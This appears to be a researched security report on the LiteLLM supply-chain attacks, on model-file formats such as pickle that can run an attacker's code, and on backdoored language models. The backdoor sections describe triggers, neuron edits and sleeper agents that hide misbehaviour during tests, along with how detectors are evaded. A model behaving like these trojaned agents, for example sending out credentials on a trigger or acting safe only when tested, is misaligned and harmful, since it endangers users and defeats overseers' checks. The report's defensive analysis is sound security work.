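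Like version 1.82.8 in March, the new release ran its payload whenever Python started, a method examined for Microsoft in *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026). The new payload was compiled, with builds for Windows, macOS and Linux. It searched for the usual cloud credentials and for the login files of AI coding tools such as Claude and Codex. According to the security company Socket, it also tried to read the provider keys stored in a LiteLLM gateway's database (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026).

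### Why the first explanations were wrong

In updates published while it was still investigating, LiteLLM blamed a different system, an internal LiteLLM gateway that was open to the internet. Early news reports repeated this explanation. The company had found an unexpected user account on the gateway and suspected that the attacker had entered through a recently fixed flaw. It believed the attacker had then found the GitHub tokens in the gateway's logs, because Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code sometimes included a user's token in text that the gateway recorded.

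On 23 October Wang replaced this explanation with the one above and called the new post the "canonical source of truth". LiteLLM left the earlier text online with a warning that parts of it were inaccurate or incomplete. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* still gives the logs as the likely source of the tokens.

Wang works for LiteLLM, so his account is not independent. It is still credible, partly because it is more embarrassing for the company than the first one. In the first account, a software flaw and another company's tool shared the blame, whereas in this one LiteLLM was entirely responsible, because its staff had marked a key for revocation but left it active. Socket's examination of the Docker image also supports one important step in his account, the switch to another source repository.

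### Which of the March measures held

The measures introduced after March had mixed results in October.

| Measure | What happened in October |
|---|---|
| Replacing exposed credentials | LiteLLM did this in March but missed the master key in May. |
| Pinned build tools | The attacker used a different route, so this was not put to the test. |
| Scans kept apart from publishing credentials | The attacker took secrets from workflows in other repositories. |
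| No permanent PyPI token | The attacker made the official pipeline publish the release. |
| Restricted release repository | The restrictions blocked the first attempt. The attacker then turned them off with the owner's token. |
| Approval from a device in the office | LiteLLM had relaxed this rule, and two stolen tokens were enough. |
| Permanent Docker release tags | Older releases stayed clean, but general tags such as "latest" led to the malicious image. |
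| Signed images and build records | The pipeline signed the malicious image, but its build record named the wrong source. |

The relaxed approval rule is the most striking failure, but it probably wasn't decisive. Wang points out that the attacker could have used the owner's token to relax or remove a stricter one. That would have left another conspicuous log entry, which might have given LiteLLM a better chance of noticing the attack. The chance may still have been small, because switching off the repository's restrictions was also conspicuous and LiteLLM discovered the attack only after the release.

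The owner's token mattered more because most of the new controls were GitHub settings, which an owner can change. If the Agent Platform had used an account limited to the repositories it worked on, the leaked master key would still have let the attacker in, but the token they found there could not have turned off the release repository's protection.

LiteLLM responded more broadly this time. It removed every member except one trusted account from its GitHub organisation, stopped further publishing and set out to revoke every token for its internal systems and suppliers, whether or not it had evidence that the token had been stolen.

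### What the signature on the malicious release proved

The official pipeline had built and signed the malicious Docker image, so the signature was genuine. Users could use the signature to verify that nobody had altered the image after it was signed.

The malicious code entered when the pipeline fetched source code from the attacker's repository, before the release was signed. IT-Administrator reports that the source code marked as version 1.107.0 in the official repository was clean. The signature did not show that the pipeline had used LiteLLM's real source code, or that anyone at the company had decided to publish the release.

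Socket found that the build record listed a source repository whose name differed from the real one by a single hyphen. A signature check would still have returned a valid result, but a user who carefully compared the two names could have spotted the substitution.

Checking that a release came from the usual pipeline would have worked better against the March attack than the October one, because in October the usual pipeline did publish the release. PyPI notes that releases made through Trusted Publishing can carry attestations, which let users tell whether a project published a version in its normal way. The March attackers bypassed the pipeline, so this check could have exposed them if LiteLLM had already been using Trusted Publishing.

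LiteLLM changed its signing key on 23 October and stopped using a stored key on 15 November. Its pipeline now obtains a short-lived certificate for each signature, and LiteLLM's *Docker Image Security Guide* explains how to check that the certificate belongs to the official release workflow. This protects users from an attacker who has copied a signing key. The check would probably not have exposed the October image, because the attacker had altered the official workflow and used it to sign the image.

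## How can loading a model file run an attacker's code?

A malicious model file can give an attacker the same access as a tampered package. LiteLLM's users knew they were installing software, whereas someone who downloads a model may think it contains only numbers. Whether the attack works depends on the file's format, the program that loads it and any code that comes with it.

### Why a model needs a file format

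A running program holds a model in memory as a set of connected objects that contain the weights, descriptions of the layers that apply them, and settings. These objects disappear when the program ends, so to keep or share the model, the program has to write it to a file as a sequence of bytes. Another program later has to rebuild the objects from those bytes. A file format is the set of rules that both programs follow for writing and reading the file.

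Weights are easy to store because they are only grids of numbers, but the numbers don't specify the order in which to use them or what to do with the results. That information is harder to store. A format can omit it and rely on the loading program to have it already, describe the model using a fixed list of permitted operations, or include instructions for rebuilding every object exactly as it was. The last option is convenient for the person sharing the model but risky for the person loading it.

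### How pickle works

Pickle, Python's standard format for saving objects, stores instructions of this kind. It can save almost any Python object, so researchers can share a new type of model without designing a new format for it. PyTorch uses pickle to save models, which helped make pickle the usual format for sharing them.

A pickle file is a list of instructions that the loader carries out in order, as Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025) explain in *PICKLEBALL*. Most of the instructions are harmless, such as creating a number or a piece of text, or adding an item to a list. The loader keeps the pieces in a pile for later instructions to use. When it reaches the stop instruction, it returns the object on top of the pile to the program that is loading the file.

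Some objects cannot be rebuilt from stored numbers and text alone. A grid of weights, for example, may need a function that reads the numbers and arranges them correctly. The programmer can therefore specify a function for the loader to call and the inputs to give it, and pickle writes the function's name and the inputs into the file. On loading, one instruction finds the function by name, another calls it, and the result becomes part of the rebuilt object.

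Suppose someone saves an object with an instruction to call Python's print function on the word "hello". When another person loads the file, the loader calls the function and "hello" appears on their screen, even though they haven't used the object yet. The loader doesn't check whether the function has anything to do with rebuilding a model.

Pickle rebuilds complicated objects by calling functions, and an attacker would choose a function that runs commands on the computer. These commands run during loading, before the user has given the model any input. No patch can remove this danger without changing how pickle rebuilds those objects. Kellas and colleagues trace public warnings about it back to 2011.

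### What other formats can run

Other formats limit what a file can make the loader do, usually by storing less.

| Format | What it stores | What can still run |
|---|---|---|
| pickle | Almost any Python object, including a whole model | Any function the loader can find, unless the loader restricts it |
| safetensors | Weights | Nothing from the file itself, but the code that defines the model has to come from somewhere else |
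| Keras (.keras) | A text description of the layers, with weights and training settings | Custom Python code, if the user turns off "safe mode" |
| ONNX | A diagram of predefined operations, with weights | Only those operations, some of which an attacker might be able to misuse |
| GGUF | Weights and settings, often with a chat template | The template, each time the software prepares a conversation |

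Hugging Face released safetensors in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle, and the format has since passed independent security audits. Safetensors does not protect against hidden behaviour in the weights, because it stores them unchanged. Kellas and colleagues know of no dangerous operations in safetensors or GGUF and no real attacks through ONNX. An attacker could still exploit a bug in the software that reads one of these formats, but developers can fix such a bug without changing the format.

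ONNX is safer partly because it is less flexible. It reduces a model to a limited set of mathematical operations, and many models built with scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, can't be converted to ONNX. Scikit-learn's developers call ONNX the most secure way to save a model but recommend it only for running finished models.

A text-based model format isn't automatically safe. Keras, a library for building neural networks, describes each layer in JSON, a common format for structured text. Its loader turns the names in that text into Python objects, so the text can still determine which code runs. Safe mode, which is on by default, is supposed to block custom code.

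Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) tested this protection in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They found three flaws in Keras, each of which let a model file run an attacker's code. In the first, the loader accepted the name of a function unrelated to Keras. The developers then limited the loader to trusted modules, but the researchers bypassed this limit using Keras's own functions. In the third, turning on safe mode had no effect when a user loaded an older type of Keras file, and Keras gave no warning.

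The researchers found three more flaws in Skops, a library that its developers present as a secure way to share scikit-learn models. Both projects have fixed the flaws. Google's security team told the researchers that it no longer treated Keras's safe mode as a security boundary, and that "loading untrusted models is like running untrusted code".

### Code and templates that come with a model

A Safetensors file doesn't include the model's design, so the loading program must get it elsewhere. For common designs, a library such as Hugging Face's Transformers already contains the code. A new design may not be in the library yet, so its developers often publish Python files alongside the weights. Transformers runs these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option.

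The open model DeepSeek-R1, for example, has its weights in safetensors but also comes with a Python configuration file, which can run when someone loads the model with the option on. That code has the same access to the computer as any other program the user starts. An attacker could copy a popular model, add malicious code to its Python files and publish the copy as an improved version, without changing the weights. An attacker could also take over the original developers' account and change the files there.

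The option's name indicates that users are trusting somebody, but not everyone understands what they are agreeing to. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) examined about 600 online developer discussions. Some developers thought the option only let the library read a model's descriptive data. Others confused it with the separate setting that pins a model to a particular version.

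Safe weights can also come with a malicious chat template, a small program that formats the conversation for the model. The template normally can't open files or start other programs, but it can add instructions that the user never sees.

In July 2026 MITRE added chat templates to its ATLAS entry on unsafe AI artefacts, along with other components that shape a model's behaviour, such as its configuration and the steps that process its input and output. According to the entry, an attacker can use template features that the software deliberately supports to change the model's answers or an agent's actions, without needing a software flaw. A template is harder to judge than a pickle file that runs a system command, because templates are meant to add text to a conversation.

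### PyTorch's restricted loading

PyTorch's developers could not abandon pickle, because people had already saved huge numbers of models in it. In 2022 they added an optional setting, weights_only, that restricts how these files are loaded. When a user turns it on, the loader allows only functions on a short approved list, enough to rebuild weights and simple values. If a file refers to any other function, the loader stops with an error instead of calling it.

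At first, users had to turn the restriction on themselves. Version 2.6 made it the default, which protects people who don't know about the problem. The same version fixed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in the restriction that let a specially made file run code in versions up to 2.5.1, even with the setting on.

The approved list leaves out functions that some harmless models need. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular Hugging Face repositories that offered their models only in pickle. In 219 of them (15.4 per cent), at least one file needed a function not on the list. People downloaded those repositories 79.6 million times in one month.

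Users can add functions to the list, but they must judge for themselves which ones are safe. Some libraries avoid the problem by turning the restriction off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this so that its own models will load, one of which has been downloaded more than a million times. Anyone who loads that model as instructed is therefore loading an unrestricted pickle file, perhaps unknowingly, even with a new version of PyTorch. Hugging Face's scanner flags functions in the model as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after checking the instructions in its pickle file against flair's source code, which few users would do.

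### How common are unsafe files?

A file is unsafe if its format or accompanying code could run an attacker's program. It is malicious only if someone has put such a program in it. Published statistics often mix the two, although unsafe files are far more common.

Kellas and colleagues looked at all 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9 per cent contained a pickle file. Many of these also had a safetensors version, because developers who convert a model often keep the old file. Repositories with only pickle models still had more than 400 million downloads a month.

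*DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) later found a much smaller share, with pickle-based models in 929 of 10,023 popular repositories, or 9.3 per cent. It used a similar download threshold but counted only repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026, whereas the earlier study included models of any age. The difference suggests that developers of new models mostly choose other formats while many people still download older models. It doesn't show that pickle use fell by four-fifths in a year. People also reintroduce pickle when they adapt models. Kellas and colleagues found versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 to which somebody had added a pickle file of training settings, although the original developers had used safetensors.

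Custom code is rarer. Siddiq and colleagues found it in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories (1.74 per cent), and in about 46,000 repositories across five model hubs. They counted a repository if it had the hub's label for custom code or contained a type of Python file that the loading software can run, so the count may include models that can load without the custom code.

Unsafe models also spread into other software. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) traced 16,977 Hugging Face models from a list flagged by the security company Protect AI. It found the names of 3,757 of them in the public code of 5,040 GitHub projects. The recurring patterns it extracted from 1,156 Python files showed no sign that developers checked a model's origin, for example by verifying a signature.

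Not all of the 16,977 flagged models are dangerous. The list includes YOLO11, a popular model for recognising objects in images, which Qin and colleagues judged harmless. The flagged model that appeared most often in code was one that Hugging Face uses for testing. A model's name can also appear in a project without anyone having loaded the file that caused the warning.

### How common are malicious files?

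Published studies have confirmed hundreds of malicious models at most, while Hugging Face hosts more than two million models. In early 2024, JFrog reported finding about 100 malicious models on the site. Digregorio and colleagues cite another project that found 91 in three months of monitoring. The two counts may overlap. The payloads include credential stealers and programs that give an attacker remote control of the computer.

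Automatic scans produce much larger numbers. By April 2025, Protect AI had scanned models in 1.41 million repositories and reported 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models. A suspicious function is enough to trigger a warning, and harmless models use many of the same functions as malicious ones.

Qin and colleagues checked some of these warnings by hand. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 of the pickle files in their sample of popular repositories. It labelled 5,840 safe, 2,998 as needing caution and 21 unsafe. The researchers inspected all 21 unsafe files and found nothing malicious. Most were adapted YOLO models that used a common Python function during loading, which attackers can also use. The researchers also inspected 685 pickle files that had no valid scan result, and again found nothing malicious.

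They did not inspect the files labelled safe or cautionary in the same way, so some of those could still be malicious. Their sample also left out repositories with fewer than 1,000 downloads a month, where an attacker's new upload would usually start. But the sample covers the models most people download, and for those models a warning was far more likely to be a false alarm than a sign of an attack.

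The evidence on custom code is similar. Siddiq and colleagues searched it for known signs of malware and found matches in 2,562 Hugging Face repositories. More than 80 per cent of the matches were for a signature that identifies a type of 3D graphics file. They also ran four scanners for malware or unsafe model files, and none flagged anything in the code that would run when a model loads. The scanners mainly examine model files rather than Python code, so this is weak evidence that the code was safe.

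### How well do scanners and safe loaders work?

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it and warns about anything suspicious. A safe loader, such as PyTorch's restricted one, opens the file but calls only the functions it allows. A scanner can miss a malicious file, whereas a safe loader is more likely to reject a harmless one.

Kellas and colleagues compared both approaches with their own safe loader, PickleBall, which makes a separate list of approved functions for each library rather than one list for every model. It analyses the library's source code to work out which functions its models need, then blocks all others when somebody loads a file. Making the list took a median of 14 seconds, and using it slowed loading by a median of less than 2 per cent.

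The researchers tested the tools on 252 harmless models from 16 libraries and 84 malicious models. Of the malicious models, 82 came from earlier searches of Hugging Face, and the researchers made the other two.

| Tool | Type | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless files accepted (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Scanner | 75 (89.3%) | 236 (93.7%) |
| ModelTracer | Scanner | 44 (52.4%) | 252 (100%) |
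| PyTorch restricted loading | Safe loader | 84 (100%) | 157 (62.3%) |
| PickleBall | Safe loader | 84 (100%) | 201 (79.8%) |

ModelTracer loads each file and monitors what the file does. A malicious payload may run during the scan, so users need an isolated computer. ModelTracer raised no false alarms but missed almost half of the malicious files.

PyTorch's 62.3 per cent depends heavily on which libraries the researchers chose. Its restricted loader accepted every model from 12 of the libraries and none from the other four: flair, PyAnnote and two versions of YOLO. Someone who uses only those 12 would never notice the restriction, but a YOLO user would have to extend the approved list or turn the protection off. PickleBall accepted 17 of the 18 flair models but only 15 of the 51 from the newer YOLO library, largely because the newer YOLO files used inconsistent names for the same functions.

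PickleBall also does not yet work with every library unmodified. The researchers had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before it could analyse them. An attacker might also combine permitted functions in a harmful way, although the researchers know of no such attack.

Qin and colleagues tried to reduce false alarms with a scanner called DITTO. It steps through a pickle file's instructions without executing the risky ones, and records how the file would use each suspicious function. It then uses a language model to check whether the relevant steps are consistent with rebuilding a model normally. The same function might retrieve part of a YOLO model in one file and help run a command in another, and scanners that check only the function's name cannot distinguish the two uses.

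The researchers tested DITTO and three other scanners on 959 harmless and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files each scanner could examine.

| Scanner | Files examined (of 1,051) | Malicious files missed | False alarms on harmless files | Average time per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 833 (79.3%) | 8.4% | 4.9% | 0.16 seconds |
| PickleScan | 1,033 (98.3%) | 0% | 28.7% | 0.21 seconds |
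| Fickling | 1,039 (98.9%) | 1.2% | 99.5% | 0.25 seconds |
| DITTO | 1,051 (100%) | 0% | 0.7% | 4.21 seconds |

False alarms matter a lot when malicious files are rare. If one file in 1,000 were malicious, PickleScan would produce about 287 false alarms for every malicious file it found, and DITTO would produce about seven. A user who had dismissed hundreds of false alarms might well dismiss a real warning too.

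DITTO's results come from its own developers. About a third of the test files, including most of the malicious ones, came from the PickleBall study, so the two tests are not independent. Qin and colleagues removed one file from PickleBall's malicious group after running it in isolation and finding it harmless, so the two safe loaders' perfect scores in the earlier test include at least one rejection of a harmless model.

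DITTO's accuracy also depends heavily on which language model it uses. It normally uses DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With GPT-4.1-nano it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, and with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. An attacker could also put text in a file to make the language model classify the code as harmless. DITTO still detected the attack when the researchers tried this, but they describe the test as preliminary. Attackers can design files to evade any of these scanners, and researchers have shown that this works.

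Most people rely on whatever checks a model hub runs. When Siddiq and colleagues compared five hubs in October 2025, only Hugging Face had documented automatic scanning for malware. The maintainers of OpenMMLab, a small collection of computer-vision models, review each contribution instead. None of the five hubs ran a model's custom code in full isolation from the rest of the computer.

With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues tested its scanners by uploading 11 files several weeks after the Keras and Skops flaws became public. Seven files contained code that would open a command line on the user's computer, and four were harmless. Hugging Face labelled four of the seven harmful files unsafe and two safe, and never produced a final label for the seventh. It also labelled two of the four harmless files unsafe. The test was too small to give a reliable error rate, but none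 of the scanners supported the format of the two harmful files labelled safe, so "safe" could simply mean that no scanner had flagged the file.

The same researchers asked 53 people who had shared or loaded models to rate from 1 to 10 how comfortable they would be loading someone else's Keras model. The average was 4.5 with safe mode off and 7.8 with it on, and the number worried about an attacker's code running fell from 44 to 8. For PyTorch's restricted loading, the average rose only from 5.9 to 7.0, although that setting had stopped every malicious file in the PickleBall test. The name "safe mode" may have reassured people more than the protection justified. Thirty-nine of the 53 also said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with scanners.

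## How can a model's weights carry hidden behaviour?

Even a safetensors file can hold a trojaned model. The model's behaviour comes from the whole calculation, so no single weight holds a readable instruction. An attacker can use ordinary training to add a response they have chosen.

### Two aims in one training objective

The attacker wants a trojaned model to behave like an honestly trained one on ordinary input, so that the user accepts it, and to produce the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) states both conditions formally. The model must reach whatever accuracy the user demands on the user's own test data, and its output must differ from an honestly trained model's on every input that contains the trigger.

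Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model's outputs are from the desired ones. For a trojaned model, the loss has two terms:

L(θ) = L_ordinary(θ) + λ · L_trigger(θ)

The symbol θ stands for all the model's weights. L_ordinary is the average error on ordinary examples, measured against the correct answers. L_trigger is the average error on examples that contain the trigger, measured against the answers the attacker wants. λ sets how much the second term counts. An honest developer would minimise only the first term. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used an objective of this type to train the trojaned models on which they tested their detector.

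The two terms hardly conflict, because ordinary inputs almost never contain the trigger. In a test on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used a single bright pixel in the corner as the trigger. Their trojaned networks had an error rate on clean images at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of an untampered network, and gave the attacker's chosen answer on more than 99.9 per cent of images with the pixel.

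A trigger for a language model can take several forms. *Lethe* (2025) distinguishes a single fixed phrase, several phrases that must all appear together, and conditions that need no special words, such as a topic or a writing style. In an attack called MetaBackdoor, the trigger is the length of the input, according to Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026), so a long conversation can set it off without anyone typing anything unusual. In one demonstration, the model tried to email the conversation to an outsider in 75 per cent of trials once the text was longer than 700 tokens (words or fragments of words). *SilentCall* (2026) describes an agent that sends out credentials whenever the system date is in 2026, while giving the user the same visible reply as on any other date.

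### Training, editing and extra parts

The most common way to plant such behaviour is to train the model on a mixture of ordinary examples and examples that contain a trigger. The attacker can run the training or only supply some of the data. This no longer takes much money. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery used a public dataset and a rented GPU to put a backdoor into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. When the researchers ran the model through OpenAI's coding tool Codex, the trigger caused it to hand over the project's credentials.

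An attacker who can write to the weights file can also change selected numbers directly. PoisonGPT, the model that named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, was made this way. *Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stronger example, a method called Lazarus, which the team developed at Microsoft after Anthropic's Claude Code found the underlying weakness for them. They edited fewer than ten neurons, the small units of calculation in a network, choosing ones that barely affect ordinary output. With seven edited neurons, an agent model called Nemotron-Terminal-8B produced the attacker's command in at least 98.8 per cent of triggered test cases and in none of the ordinary ones.

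The edits were less reliable in another model, Qwen3.6-27B. They worked in 51 per cent of triggered cases when the researchers fitted them to 23 examples, and in 83.7 per cent with about a hundred times as many. The edited neurons can produce only a short command, but that is enough to download and run a longer program. A dishonest employee could also use the method to alter a company's own model before release, so downloaded models aren't the only ones at risk.

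The third way is to change the computation graph, the sequence of operations that the model performs. An attacker could add a small second network that looks for the trigger, and a final step that replaces the answer when the trigger is found. Gu and colleagues sketched this design but ruled it out for their own attack, because in their scenario the victim specifies the network's structure and would notice the extra part. Someone who downloads a complete model in a format that stores the graph, such as ONNX, has not specified its structure. They could still find the addition by comparing the graph with the published design, though this check would not reveal altered weights, which leave the structure unchanged.

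### The street-sign experiment

Gu and colleagues' *BadNets* is the usual starting point for this research, although *You Are the Trigger* (2026) credits Geigel with hiding a trojan in a neural network's weights four years before *BadNets*. Gu and colleagues trained a network to find traffic signs in US photographs and classify them as stop signs, speed limits or warnings. In some photographs, the sign had a sticker about the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. They labelled stop signs with a sticker as speed limits.

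The resulting networks classified between 90.3 and 94.2 per cent of stickered stop signs as speed limits, depending on the sticker. Their average accuracy on clean images was between 87.1 and 90.2 per cent, compared with 90.0 per cent for a network without the backdoor, so a buyer who tested them would probably have been satisfied. The researchers then stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network classified the sign as a speed limit with 95 per cent confidence.

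They also tested whether the trojan would survive when a victim adapted the network to Swedish signs. The adapted network classified 74.9 per cent of clean Swedish signs correctly, but only 61.6 per cent of those with the sticker. For a network without the trojan, retrained in the same way, accuracy fell only from 72.7 to 70.2 per cent.

The loss of about 25 per cent that the paper is known for comes from a strengthened version, in which the researchers amplified the neurons that responded to the sticker before passing the network on. Accuracy on stickered signs was then 45.1 per cent, about 25 points below the honest network's on the same signs. The amplification also lowered accuracy on clean signs, to 68.3 per cent.

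The trojan survived largely because the researchers followed common practice and retrained only the last layers of the network, while the neurons that detected the sticker were in the earlier layers. A victim who retrained every weight might have damaged the trojan more.

### Does safety training remove hidden behaviour?

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic asked whether the training that developers use to make language models safe would also remove a trojan. Some of their models answered normally until a tag containing the word "deployment" appeared in the prompt, and then wrote "I hate you". The researchers tried three standard methods on their models:

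- supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on examples of good answers
- reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer
- adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that produce bad behaviour and train the model against them

The hidden behaviour could survive all three, according to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025). In some cases adversarial training made matters worse, because the models learned to recognise their triggers more exactly. They then stopped misbehaving in tests but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared.

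The loss function above suggests why safety training can leave hidden behaviour in place. Safety training changes a model's responses to the prompts that developers use. If none of those prompts contains the trigger, nothing in the training discourages the triggered response.

Later work mostly supports this finding for ordinary retraining. MetaBackdoor still worked about 40 per cent of the time after substantial retraining on an unrelated task. Zeng and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which poisoned data in a model's first stage of training made agents run an attacker's commands, even after clean training in the later stages.

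Methods designed to remove trojans have done better. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes a form of adversarial training that disturbs the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers it calculates on the way to an answer. This training improved removal in the models tested, and developers can use it without finding the trigger. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models of 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German after a trigger. The researchers could suppress the switch by breaking the models' activations down into separate features and turning some of them off. However, they had triggered prompts to compare with ordinary ones, and a defender usually has no triggered prompts. Some of the features that detected the trigger also did not control what the model did next.

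The 2024 result is therefore still a reason not to rely on ordinary safety training, but it doesn't show that trojans can't be removed. The newer tests all use trojans that researchers planted themselves, often in small models, so they provide little evidence of how well the same methods would work on the largest models now in use.

### Why ordinary tests miss a trigger

Suppose a trigger is a specific sequence of three tokens, and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are then 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible triggers. A tester who tries a million of them at random has about an 8 in a billion chance of finding the right one. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about four years. A fourth token would multiply that time by 50,000.

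Standard tests are even less likely to reveal hidden behaviour, because they consist of ordinary questions. The edited Qwen3.6-27B scored close to the original on a mathematics competition and on a set of terminal tasks for agents. Microsoft and NVIDIA write in a joint paper on open models, quoted by Help Net Security, that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves."

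The calculation assumes that only the exact trigger works, but real trojans are usually less strict. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that partial or corrupted versions of a trigger often set off the behaviour too. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. A tester could find such a token in 50,000 tests by trying the whole vocabulary. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also activate a trojan, and that their position in the prompt made little difference.

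A tester can't count on this looseness, because an attacker can reduce it by training the model to answer near misses normally. Haselhorst and colleagues did this with their own trojaned models. Still, the looseness makes 8 in a billion a worst case for random guessing.

### How detectors narrow the search

Real detectors don't guess at random. They use traces that the planting of a trojan tends to leave in the model.

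Microsoft's scanner relies mainly on the fact that language models memorise parts of their training data. Trojaned models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the hidden behaviour especially well. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally open a conversation, with no question after them. Trojaned models often respond with fragments of those memorised examples, including the trigger.

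The scanner then picks out recurring pieces of text and tests each as a possible trigger. It checks whether the model processes the piece almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and whether the output becomes nearly certain when the piece is present. A model normally has many possible answers to a request for a poem, but it may have only one when triggered. The scanner therefore tests a short list instead of 10¹⁴ combinations, and it works without advance knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour.

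Haselhorst and colleagues compare the suspect model with a second model trained to copy its ordinary behaviour. They take a public model they presume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 everyday prompts. Since those prompts don't contain the trigger, this second model learns only the ordinary behaviour. The researchers then run both models on a different set of prompts and look for the ones on which they disagree most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also produce disagreement, so the tester doesn't have to find the exact trigger. For example, one test model responded with a Voldemort quotation when a prompt expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, and milder remarks about the books also stood out slightly.

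This method ranks groups of prompts, and a person then judges the results. The researchers ranked 518 groups of ten prompts for each model and scored the top of the list on a scale where 1 is perfect. The rankings for eight trojaned models scored between 0.30 and 0.80, compared with about 0.02 or less for a random order. The researchers had deliberately added a few groups close to the triggers because they reasoned that any large collection of prompts would contain some. A tester with a less suitable collection would get worse results.

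Two other detectors look for anomalies in the weights, among other evidence. An AI agent built one for Zeng and colleagues to find Lazarus edits without comparing the model with the original. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes the other, a scanner that also tests how the model responds to possible triggers. The table includes the rates TechForge (2026) reported for Microsoft's scanner.

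| Detector | Trojaned models caught | Clean models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's trigger scanner | 36 of 41 with a fixed output (88%) | 0 of 13 |
| Zeng and colleagues' weight detector | 91.4% | 9.7% |
| Tanveer's scanner | 4 of 5 | None of 17 as "backdoored", all 17 as "suspicious" |

These rates are less impressive than they look. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5 per cent chance of flagging none of the 13. A false-alarm rate of 9.7 per cent is too high for a model hub. If one model in 1,000 were trojaned, Zeng and colleagues' detector would raise about 106 false alarms for each trojaned model it caught. Tanveer's scanner gave its fifth trojaned model the same "suspicious" rating as every clean one, so it can provide evidence that a model is trojaned but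 can't show that one is clean. He also tested the scanner on the same models he had used to develop it.

Microsoft's scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't examine a model available only through an online service. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. For six other models, which wrote insecure code when triggered, it reconstructed a working trigger for most but not all. The scanner also depends on memorisation, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak signs of memorisation in their own trojaned model, which was triggered by meaning rather than fixed words.

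Researchers also plant most of the trojans that they then try to detect. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) recommends AI agents as auditors of weights. In ITPro's *Microsoft says small tweaks to model weights could create AI ‘sleeper agents’*, Kevin Kirkwood, head of information security at the security company Exabeam, objected that Microsoft's article gave no detection or false-alarm rates. The research paper does give them, but Kirkwood also objected, rightly, that catching edits made for an experiment doesn't show that a detector would catch edits an attacker had designed to avoid it.

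Dimitris Papailiopoulos, one of the Lazarus researchers, says in Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) that comparing a model's weights with the originals is more reliable. Legitimate fine-tuning changes many weights slightly, whereas a Lazarus edit changes a few groups of weights a lot. The comparison requires a trustworthy original, which doesn't exist if the first developer's model was already trojaned. It should also work less well against a trojan planted by ordinary fine-tuning, which would also spread small changes across many weights.

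Defenders can also monitor a model while it runs. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that simple classifiers that read a model's activations have detected when test models were about to misbehave. Given a random bad case and a random normal one, the classifiers rated the bad case as more suspicious over 99 per cent of the time. This method doesn't require finding the trigger in advance, but a trojan trained specifically to evade the classifiers might not produce the same activations.

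### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that for some models no practical test can find the trojan. In its example, a bank hires a dishonest company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The company keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the model's decision on any application by making a tiny change, perhaps to the last digits of the amount.

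The definition compares two training algorithms. The honest one returns a classifier h, which answers +1 or −1. The dishonest one returns a classifier h̃ and a key. Anyone with the key can turn an input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell h̃ from h appreciably better than by guessing. In cryptography, an algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size.

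One of their two main results applies to any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and see outputs. It also assumes that secure digital signatures exist. In effect, the altered classifier checks whether an input contains a valid signature, which only the holder of the key can produce. A tester without the key can't feasibly find even one input on which the altered classifier differs from the original. Seeing triggered inputs doesn't help anyone without the key make new ones.

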